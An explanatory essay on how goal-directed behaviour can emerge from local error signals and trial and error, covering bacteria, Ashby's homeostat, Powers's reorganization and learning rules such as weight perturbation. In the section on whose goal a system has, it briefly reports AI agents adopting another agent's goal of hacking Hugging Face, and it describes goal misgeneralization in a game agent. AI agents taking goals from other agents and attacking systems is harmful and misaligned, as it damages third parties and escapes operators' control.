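# How trial and error over internal configurations can produce goal-directed behaviour

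## Error signals, internal configurations and goals

Goal-directed behaviour reaches the same outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. A driver who finds the usual road closed and takes another road home is behaving this way, as do many animals, some machines and some single cells. The natural explanation for the driver's behaviour is that the driver has a goal in mind. Other systems behave similarly even though no part of them holds a description of the outcome. They detect only local signs that something is wrong, and they change their internal settings until those signs go away. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, began studying such systems in the 1940s, and biologists, neuroscientists, AI researchers and philosophers now study them too.

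*Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes* (Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues, 2006) describes a simple case in an engineered strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cells carry two sets of genes, and each set produces a protein that represses the other. When growth is slow, this circuit has two stable states, with one set strongly active and the other nearly silent. One set includes an enzyme that makes the nutrient glutamine. The other includes an enzyme that compensates for trimethoprim, a drug that deprives the cell of a different essential compound. No sensor links either shortage to either set of genes. Yet in a medium without glutamine the cells moved into the glutamine-making state, and in a medium with the drug they moved into the other one. Slowed cells that faced neither shortage fell into one state or the other at random. When the researchers switched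 the medium back and forth over about two weeks, the cells changed state to match each new medium.

In the first two hours without glutamine, the group of cells leaning towards the useful state must have grown mostly because other cells switched into it, not because its own cells multiplied faster. The total number of cells hardly rose in that time, while this group gained about 15 million cells per litre and the rest lost about 12 million. Later, faster growth of cells in the useful state added to the shift. Kashiwagi and colleagues explain the switching with a mathematical model. A starved cell is less active and turns over its genetic messages more slowly, so random fluctuations can outweigh the pull of its current state and eventually push it out. In the useful state, activity is high and fluctuations rarely dislodge the cell.

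The same two questions apply to this bacterium and to every more complicated system of its sort. How can a process made up of local signals and changes of setting reach one outcome so reliably? And when does reaching that outcome amount to having a goal?

### Error signals and drives

A local error signal is a quantity, available to one part of a system, that triggers change in that part when it departs from a set value or range. In a thermostat, it is the gap between the measured temperature and the temperature on the dial. The nearest equivalent in the bacterium is low metabolic activity, which makes the present state less stable, although no mechanism compares the activity with a set value.

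A prediction error is the difference between what one part of a system registers and what another part predicted. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, describes artificial neural networks that use such errors. Each layer of units predicts the activity of the layer below it. If a unit's activity is 0.8 and its predicted activity is 0.5, its error is 0.3. The learning is local because adjusting a connection requires only the activity at one end and the error and total input at the other, not information about how the whole network is performing.

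A local drive is the tendency of a part, or of a simple regulator, to reduce its own error signal. Hunger and thirst are examples. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, measure the strength of a drive by the distance between the body's state and its set point. In the simplest version of their formula, an animal with a body temperature of 35 °C and a set point of 37 °C has a drive of 2, and warming to 36 °C reduces the drive to 1. When several variables matter, such as temperature, glucose and water balance, the formula combines their distances into one number.

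### What a system can try out

An internal configuration is a setting of whatever can vary inside a system. At least three kinds of thing fit this description, and "trying" a configuration means something different for each.

Patterns of activity are the internal configurations that change fastest, and in a brain they can change within fractions of a second. The connections stay fixed while the network tries a pattern by settling into it, and the errors rise or fall as it settles. Stenlund's networks start with small random activities and adjust them step by step to reduce the sum of the squared prediction errors. They start again with each new input. The bacterium also changes its activity while its circuit stays fixed, but the activity is that of its genes and the changes take hours.

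Connection strengths change slowly, over many trials. Trying a new set of strengths means changing them and observing how the system then performs. A change that stays in place affects everything the system does afterwards. A learned system is one whose connection strengths, or other settings, were adjusted in this way in response to data or experience, rather than fixed by hand.

A system can try out plans before it acts. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes planning as an agent anticipating how its environment will react to its actions and choosing a course that leads to success. In each trial, the system uses a model of the world to work out a plan's expected consequences, so a bad plan uses computing time instead of causing a collision. This method can fail if the model is inaccurate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone with a mislabelled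 map. Some trained neural networks also appear to compare possible courses of action internally, without a separate planning program.

### Blind trials, evaluated search and gradient descent

Systems also differ in how they get from one configuration to the next. The crudest method is blind trial and error, in which the system changes at random while something is wrong and stops when nothing is. *Exploratory adaptation in large random networks* (Schreier, Soen and Brenner, 2017) simulates a cell that works this way. When the cell's network of genes fails to meet a constraint, the network samples new configurations at random, and it stops if it reaches a stable state that meets the constraint. The homeostat, a self-rewiring machine built by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, relied on the same principle. Such a process has a rule for stopping but no measure of whether one failed configuration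 came closer than another, so it can take many trials. Twenty two-way switches, for example, have more than a million joint settings, and if only one of them works, blind sampling will need about a million trials on average.

Search with an evaluation generates candidates and selects among them by some measure of how good they are. Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, propose that single genes in yeast do something close to this. Each gene's activity fluctuates, and the gene keeps a short chemical record of whether its activity last went up or down. A signal that reaches every gene carries one further piece of information, whether the health of the cell is improving. If activity rose and health improved, activity rises again; if activity rose and health declined, it falls. The team writes the rule as

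ΔE(t) = k · sgn(ΔF(t) · ΔE(t−1)) + η

where ΔE is the change in the gene's activity, ΔF the change in the cell's health, k the size of the step, η random noise, and sgn keeps only the sign of the product. In a simulation a thousand genes followed this rule at once, and all of them responded to the same health signal. Their activities still converged close to the best combination.

A test of the idea in living cells used yeast whose growth depended on a gene controlled by a largely artificial stretch of DNA, with no recognisable site for the cell's own regulators. Most cells stayed dormant, but about one in a thousand eventually founded a colony, often after days. That is too many for mutation to explain in cells that were not dividing. The activity of a second, useless gene under the same kind of control did not rise as much, so at least part of the change happened at the gene the cell needed.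 This fits the rule well, although the experiment did not follow a gene through the individual steps of rise, comparison and further rise.

The same approach can train a neural network. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* describes a method nicknamed "twiddle", in which the system nudges one connection, keeps the change if the overall error falls, and reverses it if not. Repeating this for each connection in turn is slow. The system could instead nudge all the connections at once, but it could not then work out from a single error value which nudges helped. Working out which internal settings or past actions were responsible for an outcome is called the problem of credit assignment. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, compare it to learning a tennis serve from a coach who only gives a mark out of ten.

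Gradient descent calculates how to change the connections to reduce the error, instead of guessing. The gradient gives, for each connection, how steeply the error would rise if that connection grew slightly stronger. The method adjusts every connection by a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then computes the gradient again. Almost all modern neural networks learn this way, using backpropagation, an algorithm that computes the gradient by passing errors backwards through the layers.

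Raman and O'Leary calculate how much the missing information affects learning. Suppose a system makes a random change to all N of its connections, and makes the opposite change instead if performance gets worse. The average alignment between the resulting change and the best direction is √(2/πN), where 1 is perfect. This is about 0.08 for a hundred connections and 0.0008 for a million. If the system keeps the random change regardless of its effect, the average alignment is zero, and in a partly trained network the change tends to make performance worse. The full gradient gives the best direction, but computing it generally requires knowing all the connection strengths, and they see no feasible way for a brain to pass that much information around. They expect brains to use something in between, with several separate feedback signals that each reach a different part of the circuit.

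Backpropagation changes the connections first, and new activity results. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that in the brain, activity first settles into a pattern that fits what actually happened, and the connections then change to consolidate it. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. Backpropagation weakens connections that both expectations share, so the bear also comes to expect the smell of salmon less. If activity settles first, this side effect shows up as a new error before any connection has changed, and the network can compensate for it.

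Reinforcement learning applies trial and error to actions. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that the learner, or agent, receives only a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing, rather than the correct answer. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation an action or a probability for each possible action. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over time. Many versions discount later rewards, so that they count for less.

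Keramati and Gutkin define the reward for an outcome as the amount by which it reduces a bodily drive. The animal that warmed up from 35 °C to 36 °C would receive a reward of 1. They prove that, as long as the animal discounts the future, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time. A local drive can thus shape a long and flexible course of action, and the proof does not require any part of the animal to represent a stable body as its aim.

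### When behaviour is goal-directed, and whose goal it is

The provisional definition given at the start, reaching one outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, excludes some cases. A leaf in the wind goes wherever the wind blows, and *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* uses it as an example of plain external cause and effect. A single success is not enough to meet the definition either. Samengo (2017) points out in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that a car that travels once from one place to another need not be self-driving; the starting point and the traffic must have varied.

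But the definition also includes some odd cases, as Samengo shows with a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A tiny demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, so the gas on its own meets the definition. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the system no longer converges, because the memory still records where every molecule began. Samengo concludes that goal-directedness depends on where an observer draws the borders of the agent.

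Psychologists often define goal-directed action more strictly. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, call an action goal-directed only if the agent knows what its actions bring about and chooses them using an internal representation of the outcome it wants. The bacterium would not meet this requirement. In the standard test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then pairs the food with nausea. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops has taken the food's changed value into account.

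Much of the disagreement about goals comes from confusing the goal a designer has for a system, the goal an observer ascribes to it, and the goal the system itself has. A thermostat's designer wants the room to stay between, say, 19 °C and 25 °C, and this remains the designer's goal even if the thermostat is broken. Learned systems can depart from their designers' goals in more surprising ways. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent in a video game for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but an observer would infer from its behaviour that its goal was to move right.

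An observer can ascribe different goals to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' runs were also compatible with "move towards the tall wall" until their further tests favoured "move right". Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse in a maze, whose goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In the mathematics of *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the observer specifies which states count as good, and another observer may specify different ones. The paper adds that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, so not every ascription will fit. Formal tests of goal-directedness try to measure how well an ascription fits.

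Accounts differ on what it takes for a system to have a goal of its own. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to bring about by its own action. This excludes a wish for sunshine, which the agent cannot bring about, and a general urge to improve, which has no point of completion. They note that in most robots the designer picks both the variable and the target, and they propose that an agent could form its own goals by abstracting them from its rewards. *A Matter of Time* (2026) instead ties the most basic kind of goal to survival. A system that must keep itself going has such a goal in its bias towards states that let it continue, which the paper distinguishes from a target that a designer assigns to a machine. The paper also warns that a system may correct disturbances and maintain itself without anticipating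 anything.

*Math for AI safety* disputes the older view that software cannot have goals and that the goal always belongs to the human operator. It cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent rather than a human. The incident shows that a goal need not come from a human operator, but it does not show that the goal was the agents' own, because where a goal came from does not determine whether a system now has it. An employee, for example, can take on an employer's aim and come to hold it sincerely.

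These accounts also differ on the bacterium. Its designers wanted a circuit with two stable states, while an observer can reasonably describe the cell as seeking the nutrient it lacks. The cell has no goal if a goal requires a represented and desired outcome, but it arguably has one if a bias towards its own continued existence is enough.

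## Random rewiring until the error stops

A kitten's first reactions to a fire are unpredictable. It may spit at the flames, stalk them or nearly walk into them, but after some experience it sits where the heat is comfortable. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how a machine could change its behaviour like this without anyone rearranging its parts. He proposed that the machine rewires itself by blind trial and error, and he called such a system ultrastable.

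An essential variable is one that must stay within certain bounds for the system to survive, such as body temperature or blood sugar. An ultrastable system changes its wiring when an essential variable leaves its bounds and keeps whatever wiring it has when the variable returns.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. The fast loop connects the system with its surroundings and runs all the time. When the kitten moves, the heat on its skin changes, which affects its next movement. Depending on the wiring, this loop either corrects a disturbance or makes it worse. The slow loop runs from the essential variables to the wiring, and it changes the wiring only when one of those variables leaves its bounds. The fast loop then continues with the new wiring. If the variable still doesn't come back within bounds, the slow loop changes the wiring again.

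The parts of the wiring that the slow loop changes are step-functions, variables that hold one value for a while and then jump to another. Ashby (1947) gives the example of an electric switch, which either conducts by a fixed amount or not at all.

Ashby compares an ultrastable system with an ordinary automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the flaps that make it roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll became large enough to trigger the slow loop, the pilot would try new wirings until one levelled the plane.

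In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) finds a problem in the idea of an essential variable. An organism should die when an essential variable leaves its bounds, and if it survives, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. Part of the answer is that there are two sets of limits. The step-functions jump at values inside the lethal limits, so the rewiring starts while the organism still has time to recover.

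*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) applies the same division into two loops to artificial memories in changing environments. A fast process recalls a stored pattern and follows it as it drifts, and a slow process changes the structure of the memory only when the fast one fails. The paper warns against driving the slow process with the signal that governs the fast one. A thermostat with this flaw would rewire its controller every time an open window changed the room's temperature.

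### A self-rewiring thermostat

A thermostat that can change one connection is enough to show both loops at work. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room differs from its set temperature. At each step the deviation changes by

0.5 · s · w · x

where s and w are each either +1 or −1. The environment's sign, s, is +1 if a positive signal from the controller warms the room and −1 if it cools it. The controller's sign, w, is +1 if the controller responds to warmth with a positive signal and −1 if it responds with a negative one.

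If s·w = −1, the deviation halves at each step, and the room settles at the set temperature. If s·w = +1, the deviation grows by half at each step. Starting from 1 degree, it goes to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 and 11.4.

Suppose the room is stable with s = +1 and w = −1, and a plumber then swaps the heating and cooling pipes, so that s becomes −1. A deviation of one degree now grows and passes a bound of 10 in six steps. The slow loop then starts, and the thermostat redraws w at random at every step that begins with x outside the bound. Each draw has an even chance of being right, so the thermostat needs two draws on average. When w comes out as +1, the deviation falls back within the bound and the redrawing stops. The thermostat's wiring now matches the pipes, although it has no sensor on them and no record of which way they run.

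The average of two draws assumes that the deviation cannot grow without limit, perhaps because the heating is too weak to push the room more than 15 degrees from the set point. Without such a limit, two wrong draws in a row would take the deviation to about 26 degrees. A right draw would then reduce it only to 13, still outside the bound, and the thermostat would discard the correct wiring. Ashby recognised that a trial must last long enough for success to show, but that a long trial of a bad wiring can do serious damage.

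### The homeostat

To test his reasoning, Ashby built the homeostat. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' angles were the essential variables. Each unit sent out a current in proportion to its magnet's distance from the centre. The currents from all four units turned each magnet, so every magnet affected every other, and the connection settings determined the direction and strength of each effect.

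Every unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 25⁴ = 390,625 possible wirings. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, its unit's switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

In one experiment Ashby connected two units, waited until they were stable, and then reversed by hand the connection through which unit 1 acted on unit 2. The magnets swung out past their bounds. The switch in unit 1 moved once, and the machine was stable again. The new setting had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which cancelled out Ashby's change. When he reversed the connection a second time, the machine needed three new settings to become stable again.

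He also joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of when he designed the machine. This made the machine unstable, and it rewired itself until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, because the new wiring depended on the fibre.

Ashby then acted as the machine's trainer. He connected three units and decided that whenever he pushed magnet 1, magnet 2 should move in the opposite direction. If magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he forced magnet 3 to an extreme position, which set the switches moving. If it moved in the opposite direction, he did nothing. The machine responded wrongly in the first two tests and correctly in the next three. On this account, punishing an animal means making its present wiring unstable, and the trainer is part of the feedback loop. Researchers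 later trained cultures of living neurons by a similar rule. Ashby's single short run shows that the method can work, but not how long it usually takes.

### Trial and error in animals

Ashby believed that animals learn in the same way. He listed five conditions that define trial and error:

1. The organism makes trials only when something irritates it.
2. Each trial lasts for a limited time.
3. The trials continue as long as the irritation does.
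4. Each new trial is different from the one before, but is not specially related to it and is no better.
5. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation.

His first example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube and draws in food with a current of water. The biologist H. S. Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains into this current. At first *Stentor* carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, and when that did not help, it briefly reversed the current. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If the grains were still there when it came out, it contracted again at once, skipping the milder reactions. The grains were the same, so something inside the cell must have changed. Finally it broke away from its tube and swam off.

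Most of this fits Ashby's conditions, but the order of the reactions does not fit the fourth. *Stentor* usually tried mild, low-effort reactions before drastic ones, which suggests an inherited sequence more than a series of unrelated trials.

Ashby's other main example is an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, squealed, ran about and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After the tenth trial, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shocks began. In Ashby's account, the shocks excite the rat's brain strongly enough to change its wiring, and the changes stop once the wiring makes the rat respond to a shock by pressing the pedal. But if the process stops at the first trial that brings relief, it is unclear why a rat should need several. Ashby could reply that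 the rat pressed the pedal by accident in the early trials, before its brain had reached a stable wiring that produced the response.

Surgeons have done to animals what Ashby did to the homeostat. Marina swapped the attachments of two muscles that turn a monkey's eye, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Ashby points out that the muscles are part of the brain's environment, so crossing them is much like reversing a lever that the monkey has to pull. But his explanation also assumes that eyes failing to move together disturb the brain enough to trigger rewiring.

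Di Paolo describes a robot that adapted to a similar reversal. Its essential variables were the activities of its individual artificial neurons, and a neuron's connections became changeable when its activity was too high or too low. Simulated evolution had selected robots that moved towards a light and kept their internal changes to a minimum. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robot's neurons left their normal range and its connections began to change. Eventually it moved towards the light again, although none of its ancestors had had swapped sensors. The robot's neurons had no signal for distance from the light. Selecting for both properties had probably tied normal neural activity to successful steering, so the robot recovered its steering when its neurons returned to their normal range.

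### The cost of getting everything right at once

The thermostat had only one sign to find. Suppose a building has ten such signs and a single alarm that rings whenever any of them is wrong. Each time it rings, the system redraws all ten at random. Each draw has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of getting all ten right, so the system needs 1,024 draws on average.

If each sign instead has its own room and error signal, a sign that comes out right can stay fixed while the others are redrawn. All the signs are then right after about 4.7 rounds on average. Even if the rooms take turns, each starting only when the one before it has finished, the average is just 20 draws.

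Ashby did a similar calculation for a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second.

| How the variables become stable | Ten signs | A thousand variables |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same moment | 1,024 draws | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 20 draws | 2,000 seconds |
| Each on its own, in parallel | 4.7 rounds | about 11 seconds |

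Ashby's book gives about eight minutes for variables that take turns and half a second for variables that work in parallel, but both figures are mistakes. His own formula gives 2,000 seconds for taking turns. In parallel, a single variable takes two seconds on average, and the last of a thousand takes about eleven. The corrections do not affect his point that a brain working like an enlarged homeostat would practically never find a wiring that suited every part at once.

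He concluded that a large system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts are partly independent. He found an example in the sea anemone. An experimenter fed one side of its mouth alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials that side rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately.

Complete independence would not work either, because an animal has to coordinate its parts. A learner driver tends to swerve when changing gear. An experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering, but still has to coordinate the two on a sharp bend. Ashby therefore wanted parts that affect each other only some of the time.

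Parts with separate error signals can still disturb each other. Each unit of the homeostat had its own trigger, but its magnet also responded to the other three units, so a change in one unit could upset a setting that had been working in another. In *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, Williams (2006) simulated a homeostat in which each unit redrew only its own incoming connections. How long it took to stabilise depended on the number of units and the width of their bounds. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle (2014) simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and found that it took longer to settle with more units or more connections between them.

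Ashby's calculation also assumes that every variable has to satisfy its own demand. The simulated cell of Schreier and colleagues had to meet only one demand, which was to keep a weighted sum of all its gene activities within a certain range. A great many combinations of activities would do this. In networks of 1,500 genes where a few "hub" genes influenced many others, about half the runs succeeded within the time allowed. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that a few genes received many influences instead, only 3% succeeded. Adding eight hubs to a network without them raised the success rate from zero to about 40%.

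Success also became much rarer as the team narrowed the target range. How long a blind search takes therefore depends on what share of the possible wirings are acceptable. A large system with one loose requirement can find an acceptable wiring quite quickly, even though a small system with many strict requirements may never find one.

### Whether organisms must be ultrastable

Ashby argued that organisms have to be ultrastable, not just that his theory fitted the facts. His first premise is that an organism and its environment together form a determinate system, in which the same complete state always leads to the same next state. His second premise is that organisms sometimes switch from one regular way of behaving to another.

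Ashby illustrates the next step with a pharmacologist who tests a drug on a frog's heart. The drug slows the heart all through one day and speeds it up all through the next morning. Something must have changed overnight, and it must have been constant within each period, because otherwise the results within that period would have varied. A variable that holds one value and then jumps to another is a step-function, so the system contains at least one. If it contains many, it is ultrastable by Ashby's definition.

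To connect the step-functions with survival, Ashby adds the premise that the organism adapts by trial and error, as his five conditions define it. Such an organism makes trials only when something irritates it, so its step-functions must jump at values between the normal state of its essential variables and their lethal limits.

Ashby says a chance event in the nervous system might explain the overnight change, but would make it hard to explain why the results were so regular before and after it.

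The second premise is weaker than it looks, because much learning is gradual. As Ashby notes, a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day, and a slowly drifting variable could produce this improvement without any jump. The premise about trial and error also assumes much of what Ashby wants to prove, since it already includes trials that start with irritation and stop with relief. The yeast genes in the model of Freddolino and colleagues adapt differently, because each change depends on the result of the last one.

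Ashby admitted that direct evidence for step-functions in living things was almost entirely lacking. He could only suggest candidates, such as rings of neurons that are either silent or fully active. His argument shows that a determinate organism is ultrastable if it adapts by blind trial and error, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given organism adapts that way.

### Adequate wirings, outside bounds and wasted failures

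An ultrastable system keeps the first wiring that brings its essential variables within bounds, even if a much better one exists. Ashby had imagined a mobile homeostat that would seek out bright places. In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015), Battle built one as a small wheeled robot, with one homeostat unit for each of its two motors. The units could affect each other only through the robot's movements. Every three seconds the robot checked its motor outputs and the level of light, and if any of them was out of bounds, it drew new connection strengths at random. Battle counted a wiring as stable if it lasted a minute.

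The robot found many stable wirings, and in many of them it spun on the spot. Staying in one place is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. In a more interesting solution, the robot drove backwards in circles around the lamp, taking about 6.7 seconds for each lap, and the light never fell below the minimum. The random search did not produce all of this behaviour, because Battle had also programmed the robot to back away when it bumped into the lamp and to return to a set distance when it strayed too far.

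The online simulation *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat* lets visitors swap a similar robot's eyes after it has settled and see whether it adapts again. The instructions recommend reloading the page if the robot gets stuck in a "degenerate cycle".

Ashby expected ordinary disturbances to remove some of the poor wirings. If a wiring holds a variable close to the edge of its bounds, a small disturbance will push the variable over the edge and trigger a new search. A wiring that holds it near the middle will survive the same disturbance. Over time, the system should therefore end up with sturdier wirings. These are not necessarily useful, since a wiring that makes a robot spin on the spot may also be very hard to dislodge.

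Spinning fully satisfies the robot's bounds, and it is a failure only to someone who wanted the robot to do something else. The bounds and the sensors determine what an ultrastable system will pursue, and the search cannot test whether they are the right ones. Ashby imagines a light-seeking machine that would seek out red places with a red filter over its sensor and green places with a green filter, although its method of rewiring would be the same.

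Ashby set the homeostat's bounds himself, and he thought natural selection had set those of animals through their genes. An animal without error signals is in great danger. One seven-year-old girl could not feel pain, and her mother several times smelt burning and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) treats the bounds on essential variables as an organism's internal norms, though whose norm a given set of bounds expresses is a further question.

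The philosopher Stefano Franchi objects that Ashby's theory turns living things into passive, "sleeping" machines that act only when something disturbs them. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* replies that living systems must be active just to stay within their bounds. An animal that lies still, for instance, will run short of food. *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013) adds that a mechanism without a purpose can serve as a model of an organism that has one. If so, the whole organism could have a goal even though the rewiring is blind.

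The method's most serious weakness is that it learns nothing from failure, so after three failed trials the homeostat was no closer to success than at the start. It usually didn't retain its successes either. After adapting to one environment and then to another, it had to start from scratch when the first returned, whereas a child can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two.

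In one exception, Ashby flipped a connection back and forth repeatedly, and the machine eventually found a wiring that worked in both positions. But as the number of environments grows, finding a wiring that suits them all soon takes too long. Suppose that one wiring in ten suits any given environment and that finding one takes a second on average. Finding a wiring that suits three environments would then take 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty would take about 300 billion years.

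The homeostat's search is slow partly because, like any blind search, it treats near misses and complete failures alike. Even a rough comparison between one trial and the next would give the search some direction, and biased random walks use such comparisons.

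## Keeping the changes that help

The bacterium *E. coli* cannot steer, so it finds food by a kind of trial and error. It swims forward in a "run", then reverses the rotation of one or more of its whip-like tails and "tumbles", which turns it in a new direction. The tumbles do not favour the direction of the food, but the cell delays its next tumble while the concentration of food is rising and tumbles sooner when it is falling. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it.

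Suppose a cell can face only left or right, with an even chance of each after a tumble. It runs for two seconds when facing food but only one second when facing away. On average, it spends two-thirds of its running time moving towards the food and one-third moving away, so it drifts towards the food at a third of its swimming speed.

The cell is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the present with the last few seconds. *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell* describes the chemistry. When food molecules bind to the cell's receptors, the cell makes less of the protein that reverses its tails, so it tumbles less. Small chemical groups then attach to the receptors and make them less responsive. If the concentration stays high but steady, tumbling returns to its usual rate, and only a further rise will lengthen the runs again. Because the attached groups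 record recent conditions, the cell can detect whether conditions are getting better or worse, whereas the homeostat could detect only whether it was within bounds.

### Reorganization

The American control theorist William Powers thought that people and animals change their own control systems the way *E. coli* changes direction, a process he called reorganization. In his perceptual control theory, behaviour serves to keep perceptions near reference values, and an adult has a hierarchy of control systems that do this. A baby has to acquire most of them. Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, argues that reorganization must be very unintelligent, since it has to work before the baby has any skills.

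Powers's first version, from 1960, relied on blind rewiring of the brain, much like Ashby's. In *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, Powers (2009) recalls that for twenty years it was hard to imagine such a process being efficient enough to work. He found the answer in a 1980 book on bacterial movement. In the new version, every parameter of a control system drifts at its own steady rate. The rates stay the same while the error is falling. When the error rises, a "tumble" redraws all the rates at random. A tumble changes the direction in which the parameters drift but leaves their current values in place, so the system keeps the progress it has made.

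Powers wrote a computer demonstration in which a dot moves across the screen and the user tries to get it into a circle. The only control is the space bar, which sends the dot in a new random direction. He reports that users on average get the dot there at least half as fast as if they could steer. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the user immediately drops every heading that takes the dot away from the circle and keeps each of the others until it stops bringing the dot closer. The dot then travels about 1.75 times the straight-line distance, so its progress toward the circle is about 57% as fast as with direct steering.

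In two dimensions, Powers found this method 50 to 70 times more efficient than random jumps, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. The table gives the average number of trials needed to get ten times closer to the best setting, assuming that the error depends only on the distance from that setting and that the random jumps never land further from it than the starting point.

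| Number of variables | Random jumps | Random headings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about 7 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 80 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 900 |

Random headings still become less useful as variables are added, because most of them point almost at right angles to the target. With 50 variables, the same calculation gives a path about 11 times the direct distance. Powers used the method to solve simultaneous equations and found it slower with more variables but respectably fast even with 50. *Characterising the learning process in the Vector representation* adds that progress tends to come in short bursts between long periods of little change. The method can also get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best available.

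Powers's most ambitious simulation had 14 control systems, one for each joint angle of an arm. At first every system affected every joint, so the systems disturbed each other and there were 196 weights (14 × 14) to adjust. In the "local" mode, each system changed its own 14 weights according to its own error. In the "global" mode, all 196 weights tumbled together according to a single combined error. Both modes removed most of the unwanted connections, and the local mode was only a little faster.

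Blind search was far slower with a shared alarm than with separate ones. A graded total is more useful than an alarm because it falls when a joint change helps overall, even if most of the system is still wrong. But Powers gives no timings, and the scaling rules for random perturbation suggest that the gap between the modes would widen with many more systems.

He also suggested how local errors could lead to behaviour that looks purposeful. If the system that regulates blood sugar cannot keep it steady, even after reorganizing, the falling sugar disturbs a higher system and the animal feels hungry. If its usual ways of finding food fail, the food-seeking system starts to reorganize as well. The arm simulation had only one level, so it did not test whether errors pass from one level to the next in this way.

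Powers contrasted reorganization, in which bad outcomes make behaviour change, with the theory of reinforcement, in which good outcomes make it persist. He objected that reinforcement cannot explain why water is no reward for a hungry animal. This objection does not apply to Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which defines a reward as a reduction in a drive, because water does little to reduce hunger. The contrast is also less sharp than Powers suggests, since *E. coli* keeps going when conditions improve and changes direction when they get worse. Marken, in *Mind Readings*, describes the bacterium's random walk as "trial and error as a control process", which covers both responses.

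### Why random nudges lead downhill

*E. coli* mainly needs to know whether conditions are improving. A learning rule called weight perturbation also uses the amount by which they improve. The system measures its error, nudges all its parameters at random, measures the error again, and then changes the parameters by

Δw = −η[E(w + σξ) − E(w)]ξ/σ

Here w is the list of N parameters, such as the connection strengths of a neural network, and E is the error. The nudge is σξ, where σ is a small number that sets its size and ξ is a list of N independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The learning rate η sets how far the system moves. The system moves in the direction of the nudge if the error fell and in the opposite direction if it rose.

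When the nudge is small, the error changes by about σ(g·ξ), where g is the gradient and g·ξ stands for g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_Nξ_N. The rule then becomes

Δw ≈ −η(g·ξ)ξ

The first parameter, for example, changes by −η(g₁ξ₁² + g₂ξ₂ξ₁ + g₃ξ₃ξ₁ + …). The average of ξ₁² is 1, and the average of a product of two independent nudges, such as ξ₂ξ₁, is 0. The average change is therefore −ηg₁, the same step that gradient descent would take. The other terms interfere by changing the first parameter in response to the effects of nudges to other parameters, and they cancel out only over many trials.

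The size of this interference follows from splitting ξ into a part u along the gradient and N − 1 parts at right angles to it. The squared length of the change is η²|g|² times u²(u² + the sum of the squares of the other parts). On average u⁴ is 3, and u² times the square of each other part is 1. The total is 3 + (N − 1) = N + 2, so the mean squared size of the change is

η²|g|²(N + 2)
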